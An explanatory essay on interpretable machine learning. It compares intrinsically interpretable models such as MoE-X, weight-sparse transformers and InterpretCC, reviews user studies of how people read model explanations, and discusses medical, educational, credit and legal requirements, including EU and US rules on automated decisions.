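Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) introduced MoE-X in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. Each of its internal units is meant to respond to one recognisable thing. The design relies on the observation that this is more likely in a very wide layer where few units are active at a time. Such layers require a lot of computation, but a mixture of experts is mathematically equivalent to one wide layer with most of its units switched off. MoE-X also encourages few active units within each expert, and sends each token to the experts that would activate the fewest units.

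In tests on chess and ordinary text, MoE-X performed about as well as comparable dense models, in which every unit takes part in every prediction. On text, it had a lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than GPT-2, a dense model from 2019, and its units were easier to interpret than the latents of a sparse autoencoder. But MoE-X is a mixture of experts, which has many more parameters in total than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token, and normally predicts better for that reason. MoE-X could therefore beat GPT-2 even if making it interpretable reduced its performance, so an ordinary mixture of experts of the same size is a better comparison.

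In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, OpenAI's Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) force most of a model's weights to be exactly zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For a simple task, such as deciding whether a piece of Python text should close with a single or a double quotation mark, they then remove everything the model doesn't need, leaving a small circuit that a person can trace from input to output. At a similar loss, these circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

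Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces capability. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Larger models can be more capable at the same level of interpretability, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling-8B has several hundred times as many parameters.

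| Design | What a reader can follow | Reported effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | How concepts add up in the last step | Small in the scaling fits, with no matched model at full size |
| MoE-X | What many individual units respond to | About equal to dense models, with more parameters in total |
| Weight-sparse transformers | A whole circuit for a simple task | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for similar ability |

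The three projects differ in size, data and measures of interpretability, so this table can't establish a general law. Still, the performance loss seems to grow with the amount of computation that a person is supposed to follow. The concept module loses little performance partly because it leaves the preceding network unchanged and lets through information that the concepts don't capture. Sparse weights constrain every step of the computation, and nobody has yet made that practical for a large model.

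## Do people understand the explanations?

Giving up performance for an explanation makes sense only if the explanation helps the person who reads it. It can help in at least four ways, but studies often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

| Outcome | How to measure it on the signal-processing course |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ask teachers to rate it from 1 to 5 |
| Predicting the model | Ask what the network would output if the student's quiz results improved |
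| Noticing errors | Ask which of the network's predictions are wrong |
| Making better decisions | Check whether teachers offer help to more of the students who need it |

Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another. A teacher who has the curves of an additive model can work out its prediction exactly, but may not realise that the prediction is wrong for a student who studies from downloaded lectures. Another teacher who knows the student might spot the mistake at once without understanding the model.

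### What the 56 teachers saw

Swamy and colleagues measured only the first outcome in their study of InterpretCC. They recruited the 56 teachers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The teachers worked at every level from primary to graduate school, and about half had taken an online course or helped to make one. Three of the four students had failed the course. For each student, the teachers saw explanations from four networks in random order.

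- Feature gating came with a short list of features, such as quiz speed and time spent on problems, and a graph of the student's behaviour on each one over the four weeks.
- Group routing came with a group of features, such as "proactivity", a definition of it, and a graph of the student's score for it over the same weeks.
- The neural additive model, which adds up one contribution per input, uses 180 "feature-weeks" (45 features in each of four weeks). Teachers saw a bar chart of 15 of them: the five most positive, the five most negative and five with almost no effect.
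- The self-explaining network (SENN) came with its five numbered concepts, each a grid of 180 importance scores, so there were 900 scores in total.

Unsurprisingly, teachers preferred two features to 900 scores. But only the two versions of InterpretCC came with graphs of what the student had done, which is what a teacher needs to write feedback. This difference has little to do with the networks, since the researchers could have added the same kind of graph for the additive model's most important features.

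The additive model also appeared without its main attraction, the curves that show how its output changes with each feature. According to Swamy and colleagues, the text beside the bar chart described the importance scores as independent of the student's behaviour. But in an additive model, a feature's contribution depends on the student's value for that feature.

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the presentation may have influenced the ratings. They refined it in four pilot rounds with eight participants and considerably simplified the explanations of the two rival networks. They also argue that showing only the additive model's five most important features would have been unfair, because the others also contribute to the prediction. This is a good reason to show a longer list, but it doesn't explain why the student's behaviour was missing.

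### What the ratings support

The teachers rated each explanation on five criteria and ranked the criteria by importance. The overall score weights the criteria accordingly.

| Criterion | Feature gating | Group routing | SENN | Neural additive model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 | 0.28 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 | 0.23 |
| Actionability | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 | 0.21 |
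| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 | 0.16 |
| Conciseness | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 | 0.12 |
| Overall | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.20 | |

Feature gating clearly did best overall. Group routing beat SENN by only 0.03 points, which is surprising because people had defined and named its groups (e.g. "proactivity"), while SENN's concepts were only numbered. Teachers found group routing's explanations much more concise than SENN's but also much less complete. An explanation of one group with two features may be too short.

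SENN scores highest for completeness, but only 0.09 points above feature gating. The preprint's statistical analysis also shows that the differences in completeness between networks depended on which student the teachers were looking at. Four students are too few to show which network would score highest for the other students in the course.

Swamy and colleagues say that feature gating scored significantly higher than both rival networks on every criterion except completeness. They used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of averages and allows for the number of comparisons. The claim is plausible for usefulness, where feature gating leads SENN by 0.58 points. It is hard to believe for trustworthiness, where the lead is 0.14. Given the standard deviations they report, the usual form of the test would need roughly 600 ratings per network to detect such a small difference, and 56 teachers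 rating four students produce only 224. (A test that compared each teacher's ratings with that teacher's other ratings might detect it, but they don't describe one.)

The difference between the two versions of InterpretCC is uncertain too. Feature gating scored 0.35 points higher than group routing on usefulness, but Swamy and colleagues report that it was not significantly better.

The median teacher took 22 minutes to read 16 explanations and give 80 ratings, which is less than a minute and a half per explanation. This may be realistic for a busy teacher, but it is not long enough to study 900 importance scores. Teachers who rated SENN's explanation as complete may have been judging how much it showed rather than how much they understood.

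The researchers withheld the students' actual results and the networks' accuracy from the teachers to avoid influencing their ratings. This also makes the trustworthiness scores hard to interpret. Teachers rated whether an explanation let them judge if they should trust the model, but nobody checked whether their judgements were right.

That check would have been fairly easy, because the researchers know how every student did. They could have asked two groups of teachers to find the wrong predictions and given explanations to only one group.

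The study didn't include LIME or SHAP, so it doesn't show that teachers prefer InterpretCC to the post-hoc explanations it is supposed to replace. The teachers also didn't use the explanations to help real students. Swamy and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that general conclusions would require a much larger study with more tasks and more kinds of experts.

### Experiments that measure what people do

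Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The researchers varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see how it calculated its prediction or only the result. Apart from this, the models were functionally identical, so any difference in behaviour came from what people saw. The teacher study, by contrast, changed the network, the length of the explanation and the type of graph at the same time.

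Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. Seeing how the model worked even made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. Someone busy following the arithmetic may pay less attention to how strange the apartment is. If they are right, a teacher who carefully reads an exact explanation might be less likely to ask whether the student is unusual.

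Bell and colleagues also tested understanding directly in their public-policy study by asking people to predict a model's output and identify its most important feature. They found that black boxes with explanations could be about as understandable as interpretable models. One reason they suggest is that extra information about a model can confuse people.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of image classifiers on nearly 1,000 participants. It covered heat maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, and two kinds of prototype network, including the type Rudin recommends. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and had to pick the right label.

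The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and people couldn't reliably use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants' judgments of which image patches looked similar also differed from those of the prototype networks. This is a problem because a prototype network's explanation is that two patches are alike. The explanation is faithful, since the network did use those similarities, but the reader doesn't see the similarity it refers to.

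Participants still preferred models with explanations, even though the explanations didn't help them catch mistakes. They wanted a model without explanations to be about 6 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and about 11 points more accurate for high-risk ones, before they would switch to it.

More recent experiments have found similar effects for explanations written by language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered factual questions with the help of a language model. They relied more on the model's answers when these came with explanations, whether or not the answers were correct. They relied less on incorrect answers if the model also gave sources, or if its explanation contained inconsistencies.

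Whether such an increase in reliance is bad depends on how good the model is. Suppose the course network is right about 80 of 100 students, and explanations make a teacher more willing to accept its predictions (the numbers are invented):

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions the teacher accepts | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions the teacher accepts | 50% | 80% |
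| Mistakes the teacher catches, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 66 | 76 |

The teacher now makes better decisions despite catching fewer than half as many mistakes. Accepting every prediction would be even better, giving 80 correct decisions. If the network were right about only 50 students, the same change in behaviour would reduce correct decisions from 60 to 55. An experiment that reports only the accuracy of final decisions can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it has only made people more willing to accept the network's predictions.

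*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) measured how confident people were in a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People who saw the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

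These effects may differ for InterpretCC, because a fluent paragraph from a language model is very different from a list of two features. But they suggest that high ratings for completeness or trustworthiness could be a warning sign if the ratings come from the amount of detail.

Although explanations sometimes make people too trusting, heat maps in Senoner and colleagues' experiment made radiologists more likely to overrule the software when it was wrong. One difference is that a radiologist can look at the highlighted part of an X-ray and judge whether there is a lesion there. Most people can't check a bird prototype in this way, and a teacher who has never met the student can't check "quiz speed". Explanations are probably most useful when they direct people to evidence they can assess for themselves.

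### Choosing features that people understand

If an explanation names features, its readers need to know what those features mean. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) measure this before training and use the result to choose the features. For their Feature Understandability Scale, people rate eight or nine statements about each feature on a five-point scale. The statements cover whether people understand the feature and how it is measured, and whether they see how it relates to the outcome.

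The ratings covered two public datasets, one for predicting which customers will leave a telephone company and one for predicting from medical measurements whether someone smokes. Excluding responses that were incomplete or took less than three minutes left 54 of the original 163. Each feature had about 13 or 14 ratings on average.

An algorithm finds the ten most predictive features, and the model uses the five of these that people understand best. For comparison, Rossberg and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on the five most predictive features.

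| Dataset | Model | Balanced accuracy, most predictive | Balanced accuracy, most understandable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Decision tree | 74.56 | 73.08 | −1.48 |
| Customers | Random forest | 75.05 | 75.26 | +0.21 |
| Smoking | Decision tree | 76.05 | 75.57 | −0.48 |
| Smoking | Random forest | 75.70 | 75.49 | −0.21 |

Both the loss of accuracy and the gain in understandability are small. On a scale from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), the average difficulty of the chosen features fell by 0.30 to 0.36 points. For smoking, both models kept age and gender, and replaced triglycerides and two liver measurements with waist size, blood sugar and LDL cholesterol. Each dataset was split into training and test data only once, so differences in accuracy this small could easily be due to chance.

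Excluding confusing features before training has an advantage over making the explanation friendlier afterwards. The model never receives those features, so leaving them out of the explanation hides nothing. Excluding them may reduce performance, which researchers can measure, but it doesn't reduce faithfulness, a loss that is much harder to detect. On the signal-processing course, teachers could have rejected "RegPeriodicityDayHour" before anyone trained a network on it.

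The ratings only record how well people think they understand a feature, though. Oddly, people rated "Partner" the hardest customer feature to understand and "hearing (left)" the hardest medical one. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people understood the words but not the scale of measurement. They didn't restrict the survey to the people who would read the explanations, and they haven't yet reported whether readers find the new explanations easier to understand.

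Their examples show that understandable features aren't enough. One explanation predicts that a customer will stay and adds that not having a month-to-month contract "detracted from this prediction". Most readers would expect the opposite, since a monthly contract is easy to leave. Another explanation, from the comparison model, mentions a "tenure of 6487.79". This dataset records tenure in months, so the customer would have been with the company for more than 500 years. The words are familiar, but a reader can't tell whether the model is strange or the explanation is wrong.

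### Do Guide Labs' concept names make sense?

Concepts need good names even more than features do, because the name is often all the reader sees. Guide Labs had a language model name the roughly 33,000 concepts in Steerling-8B. A language model can produce a convincing name for almost any set of words, even unrelated ones, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people.

For each concept, they listed the words that are unusually common in texts with that concept, using a score called lift:

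$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

Here $P(w \mid c)$ is how often the word $w$ appears in texts with concept $c$, and $P(w)$ is how often it appears in all texts. If "plaintiff" is 20 times as common in texts about lawsuits as in all texts, its lift is 20.

In the first phase, nine people saw only these words for a sample of 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. The average rating was 3.52 out of 5. The words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%.

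In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same words, without knowing where the names came from. No one rated a name they had written. Some of the names belonged to similar but different concepts, to check that people weren't approving every plausible name.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' language model | 3.98 |
| A person in the first phase | 3.50 |
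| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

The language model's names did better than the human-written ones, and both did clearly better than the wrong names. This is good evidence that the names usually fit their words. But the second phase covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand.

The study also tested the names without testing Steerling-8B. The word lists came from texts that a separate program had labelled with each concept, so they show what the concept means in the training data. The network may have learned something else from those labels. The variable called "sports" that also encodes gender would do well in this study if its word list mostly contained teams and tournaments. Nobody had to predict what Steerling-8B would write or notice when a concept had caused it to make a mistake.

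*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a broader set of tests for concepts that a text classifier learns. In one, participants saw four highlighted pieces of text and had to find the one that didn't belong to the same concept, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Participants also rated the concepts for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. These two tests used 42 participants. Another 24 were tested on forward simulatability, or how well they could predict the model's output. Finding the odd one out is a better test than rating concepts because it has a right answer, but only the prediction test shows whether the concepts help people understand the model.

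### When people prefer what they already believe

Swamy and colleagues reported in 2023 that people tend to prefer explanations that match their prior beliefs. In *Trusting the Explainers*, published the same year, they interviewed 26 university educators about explanations from LIME and SHAP. The educators disagreed about which explanations were the most trustworthy. We should expect such disagreement if people judge an explanation by what they already believe about students.

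This preference is partly reasonable. If a network predicts well and a teacher knows a lot about students, an explanation that contradicts the teacher is somewhat more likely to be wrong. But people often read explanations to find out whether the network is doing something they wouldn't expect, and in that case the surprising explanations are the important ones.

Suppose the course network relies on the hour when students log in. One post-hoc method correctly reports the login hour, and another reports irregular study, which is correlated with it. Most teachers would probably find the second explanation more useful and trustworthy, because they already believe that regular study matters. If the university chose a method based on teachers' ratings, it would choose the unfaithful one. If it kept adjusting the explanations to improve the ratings, they would gradually reflect more of what teachers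 believe about students and less of how the network works.

The teacher study was vulnerable to this effect. The teachers didn't know which predictions were right, so they had to decide whether to trust a network based mostly on their own beliefs. Their preferences would matter less if they were choosing between faithful explanations, but InterpretCC's explanations are faithful only about which features reach the predictor. If the selector encodes its decision in its choice of features, teachers will give a sensible-looking code better ratings than one made of subtitle size and player volume.

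People can make good use of an explanation they don't like. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, far fewer students trusted the classifier once explanations showed that it was relying on snow. The explanations failed if judged by whether people liked what they saw, but they succeeded in helping students notice that something was wrong.

One way to reduce the conflict is to let people choose between models instead of between explanations of the same model. Rudin and colleagues suggest this for equally accurate decision trees. Teachers could then follow their preferences without being misled about how the chosen tree works. But they might still pick the tree that confirms what they already thought, and never find out that the login hour predicts failure just as well.

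## What sensitive applications require

The harm done by a wrong prediction or a bad explanation depends on what people do with it. If the course network wrongly predicts that a student will pass, nobody offers the student help. If it correctly predicts failure from weak quiz results but the explanation gives irregular study as the reason, the teacher sends reminders to someone who needs a tutor. And if the teacher can't understand the explanation, they won't notice that the network has counted downloaded lectures as unwatched.

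In a hospital or a court, the same failures can lead to someone's death or years in prison. High stakes make all of these failures more harmful, so they alone can't determine which requirement to relax. Someone who mainly fears wrong predictions will want the most accurate model, even if it is opaque, while someone who mainly fears hidden mistakes will want a model that people can read.

### "No margin for error"

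Swamy and colleagues argue for built-in explanations on the grounds that "there is no margin for error" when people use a model's predictions to make decisions. The five needs they list for explanations (speed, faithfulness, actionability, clarity and consistency) don't include correct predictions.

"No margin for error" makes more sense as a requirement for explanations than for predictions. Applied to predictions, it would rule out every model for the signal-processing course, since even feature gating makes wrong predictions for some students. Mistakes in explanations are also harder to discover. Teachers know who failed by the end of the course, but they may never learn that an explanation named the wrong feature, which is a good reason to be stricter about explanations. This also counts against InterpretCC, because its selector can choose features for reasons that the explanation doesn't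 show.

Each need also matters more in some applications than in others. A half-hour wait doesn't matter for a weekly message to students, but it does for a patient who is struggling to breathe. Swamy and colleagues concede that InterpretCC's explanations for the breast cancer data aren't actionable, because they refer to groups of cell nuclei. A pathologist may not mind, since the diagnosis itself determines what to do next.

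They would also accept an explanation with a level of confidence, which a post-hoc method could provide. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the uncertainty of Shapley values. However, a doctor can't tell from a narrow margin of error around a feature's Shapley value whether changing that feature would change the prediction.

### The case for testing instead of explaining

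The main counterargument starts from medicine, where doctors have used drugs because patients got better, even when no one knew how the drugs worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

Some treatments with convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave some people at high risk of lung cancer high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than those who received neither.

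On this view, a hospital should treat a network like a drug by testing it for one specific use, comparing patient outcomes with those under current practice, and continuing to monitor it afterwards. Choosing a less accurate model because it is readable would harm patients unless readability brought a benefit that offset the extra mistakes. An explanation could even encourage misuse. A doctor who reads that low blood pressure raised the predicted risk may try to raise the patient's blood pressure, even though the network learned only a correlation.

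According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) object for a different reason. They accept that explanation techniques can be useful for understanding a model in general, but not for judging a single decision. Users often can't tell whether an explanation of one case makes sense, so they rely on intuition. For example, a heat map may highlight an area that a doctor recognises as a kidney. This reassures the doctor, but nobody knows whether the network detected a kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

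The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which covers a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor these systems instead. An auditor can compare thousands of heat maps and notice that many highlight a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a pattern a doctor can't see from one patient's heat map.

Santa Clara University's *Beyond explainability* gives an example of false reassurance from IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. For a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a drug used only when the cancer has spread there, and cited a study showing that the drug works. The citation made a dangerous recommendation look well supported. An oncologist could easily spot this mistake by comparing the patient with those the drug is meant for, but a heat map or a list of weights gives the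 doctor much less to check.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a project in the mid-1990s, described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.)

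Another model in the project learned readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home.

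The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too. So they chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that pattern by changing one weight.

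Ordinary performance tests would not have caught this problem. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training data, so a model that treated asthma as protective would score better on them. Reading the model first was cheaper and safer than a clinical trial, which might have revealed the mistake, but only after some asthmatic patients had gone without the care they needed.

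Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which describes 14,199 patients with 46 features each. They trained a generalized additive model and a version that also included ten pairs of features.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

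The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them at roughly 0.86. The additive model with pairs therefore came close to matching them, so in this case the readable model performed only slightly worse.

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. A doctor can see this in the graph for asthma and either delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Redrawing takes judgement, because the data don't show how many asthmatic patients would die without intensive care. Changing the term after training is safer than deleting the asthma column beforehand, because without that column, related features such as wheezing could pick up part of the pattern.

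The graphs showed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect this is because these patients received care earlier or more aggressively. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old neural network had probably learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody realised it at the time because the rule-based model happened not to have learned those rules.

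Someone who favours testing could reply that the model was right and the researchers were using it for the wrong purpose. Caruana (2022) partly agrees in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. The original model works well for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under usual care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. A careful analyst might have seen the mismatch without reading any model, but the researchers noticed it because they saw the asthma rule, and they noticed the other patterns only when they saw the graphs.

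Not every faithful explanation would have helped. Feature gating might have shown that a prediction used age, asthma and blood pressure. Most doctors would find that list sensible because they would assume that asthma had raised the risk. A SHAP explanation of the neural network would probably have given asthma a negative value, which might have alerted someone. Running the network on the same patient with and without asthma would show the effect directly, but someone would have to think of testing asthma. The additive model is useful because it shows the direction of every effect, including those nobody thought to test.

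### Replies to the critics

Cinà and colleagues argue that hospitals need not choose between testing a model and explaining it, since they should test it thoroughly whether or not it is readable. They also find the comparison with drugs misleading. They argue that a complex predictive model is more like a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because its users need to understand how it can go wrong. They add that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often involve unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. Developers could use explanations to reject implausible models before a trial begins, as the pneumonia researchers did.

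They answer Ghassemi and colleagues by distinguishing data whose individual features are meaningful, such as glucose levels, from data whose features are not, such as pixels. If an explanation of a prediction from health records lists a patient's glucose and weight, a doctor can compare these with other test results and decide whether the prediction is plausible. The doctor might also see that the model has treated a worrying lab result as harmless.

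This seems right about readability, but readability doesn't make an explanation faithful. If a post-hoc method attributes a prediction to glucose when the model relied on something else, even a competent doctor will check the wrong thing. Cinà and colleagues recommend using a simple, readable model whenever possible, which avoids this problem.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi, 2026) argues that qualified experts should check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance, instead of trying to explain the system afterwards. It distinguishes trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which it bases on consistent performance and outputs that people can verify.

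However, they explicitly exclude intrinsically interpretable models from their criticism. Someone can therefore agree with them that post-hoc explanations are unreliable and with Rudin that a hospital should use a readable model if it predicts equally well. The comparison with drugs challenges Rudin more strongly, because it would support using the opaque model whenever that model is more accurate.

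Some writers expect doctors to make up for bad explanations, which is risky because experiments have found that explanations often make people accept wrong predictions more readily. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, for example, calls explainability a clinical and ethical imperative even though explanations may be unstable or misleading, and relies on a clinician to oversee the process.

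### When is a less accurate model worth it?

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have a serious illness. An opaque model misses 16 of the 200, and a readable one misses 20. If clinicians simply follow the models, the opaque one saves four more patients from a missed diagnosis. But if the readable model's explanations help clinicians catch 4 of its 20 misses, both models leave 16 patients undiagnosed. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

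This break-even point assumes that clinicians catch none of the opaque model's mistakes and that explanations never mislead them. Changing these assumptions makes the readable model's task harder:

| | Misses by the opaque model | Left after clinicians' checks | Misses by the readable model that clinicians must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians follow the opaque model | 16 | 16 | 4 of 20 |
| They catch 2 of its misses without explanations | 16 | 14 | 6 of 20 |
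| The readable model's explanations also lead them to dismiss 3 correct detections | 16 | 14 | 9 of 20 |

False alarms matter as well. If clinicians become more suspicious because of explanations and call back an extra 1% of the 9,800 healthy people, 98 more people undergo further tests. That may be acceptable if they need to give a blood sample, but less so if they need a biopsy.

Before giving up any accuracy, the hospital would need to know:

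- how many patients clinicians miss when using each model, including the opaque model with post-hoc explanations
- how often explanations help clinicians catch a mistake, and how often they make them reject a correct prediction
- how many extra false alarms there are, and what the follow-up tests involve
- whether the missed patients have a form of the illness that needs urgent treatment
- whether the results hold in another hospital and a year later

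The third option in the first comparison, an opaque model with heat maps, might be the best choice. In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did better with heat maps than with predictions alone.

Two hundred ill patients are also too few to establish whether the example's two models, which detect 92% and 90% of cases, really differ. If the hospital tested them on separate groups of 200 ill patients, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points, the hospital would need about 3,200 ill patients in each group. Running both models on the same patients would reduce that number, but a clinician who has diagnosed a patient using one model can't then judge the same case independently using the other.

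If the models are equally accurate, the readable one doesn't need to help clinicians catch extra mistakes to do as well as the other, as long as its explanations don't make their decisions worse. Equal accuracy may be common for tabular data, so the hospital should look for an accurate readable model before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

### How the fields differ

| Field | Performance | Faithfulness | Understandability |
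|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Missed illness and needless treatment both do harm | Doctors need the real reasons if they use them to overrule the model | Readers are specialists, who can check lab results but not pixels |
| Education | A false alarm costs little if it only leads to an offer of help | A wrong reason leads to the wrong help | Teachers need to know what to do next |
| Credit | A mistake costs the lender money or the applicant a loan | Reasons for a refusal must be the ones the score used | Applicants need to correct their data or improve their chances |
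| Criminal justice | A mistake can cost a defendant's freedom or endanger other people | The defence has to challenge the real reasons | Defendants, lawyers and judges all need to follow the reasons |

The argument for testing a model instead of explaining it is strongest in medicine, where hospitals can run trials and often find out whether a diagnosis was right. A lender doesn't usually find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and a court can't observe whether someone in prison would have committed a crime outside. Performance figures in lending and criminal justice therefore cover only some of the people the model is used on, and testing on past cases can't fill in the rest.

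A doctor and a patient usually want the same result, so the doctor can check the explanation on the patient's behalf. But a rejected applicant or a defendant is often in conflict with whoever uses the model, so they need to be able to check the explanation themselves. With the three rules that CORELS learned, a defendant only has to check their sex, age and number of prior offences. With COMPAS, any of more than 130 inputs could be wrong, and the defendant wouldn't know how much a mistake had affected the score.

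In education, the requirements depend on what the university does with the prediction. When a teacher uses it to offer extra tutoring, a useful explanation matters more than a few points of accuracy. But if the university uses it to decide who may continue a degree, the requirements are much closer to those in credit or criminal justice.

Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, note that common explanation techniques explain why a model made a prediction but not what anyone should do next. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different prediction, can help the affected person but are less helpful to a developer who wants to correct the model.

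### European law on automated decisions

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitled the customer to an explanation that would allow them to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

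datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central passage of the judgment. A company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness, and "concise" and "intelligible" are about understandability. This part of the ruling doesn't require the score to predict well.

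The company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its algorithm. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), if the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

The Court also accepted that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company can do this for a black box by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. For example, it could find that the applicant would have received the contract if they had made no late payments in the past year. SHAP values alone wouldn't reliably show this. The ruling therefore doesn't require a readable model, but a plausible list of important features seems unlikely to satisfy it if the model relied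 on other features.

This GDPR right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. In 2023, the CJEU interpreted this category broadly enough to include a credit score if another company "draws strongly" on it. A teacher who considers the course network's prediction along with other evidence, and then offers tutoring, would probably fall outside the rule.

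The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This mainly concerns understandability, though developers must also provide information about accuracy. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither article specifies a test for whether an explanation matches the model's computation.

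Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that they believe significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A university might tell a rejected applicant that a predicted grade was one of three factors, without explaining how the model predicted it. It isn't clear whether that would satisfy Article 86.

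The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers uses listed in an annex, including many in education, credit and criminal justice. It doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device. Patients may therefore have less right to an explanation under Article 86 than loan applicants do.

A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements. According to the National Law Review, those for stand-alone systems in education, credit assessment and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

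### American rules on credit, medicine and sentencing

US lenders have had to explain credit refusals since long before neural networks became common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and telling them only that their score was too low isn't enough. The rule also requires faithfulness, because the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the lender's model is too complicated to explain.

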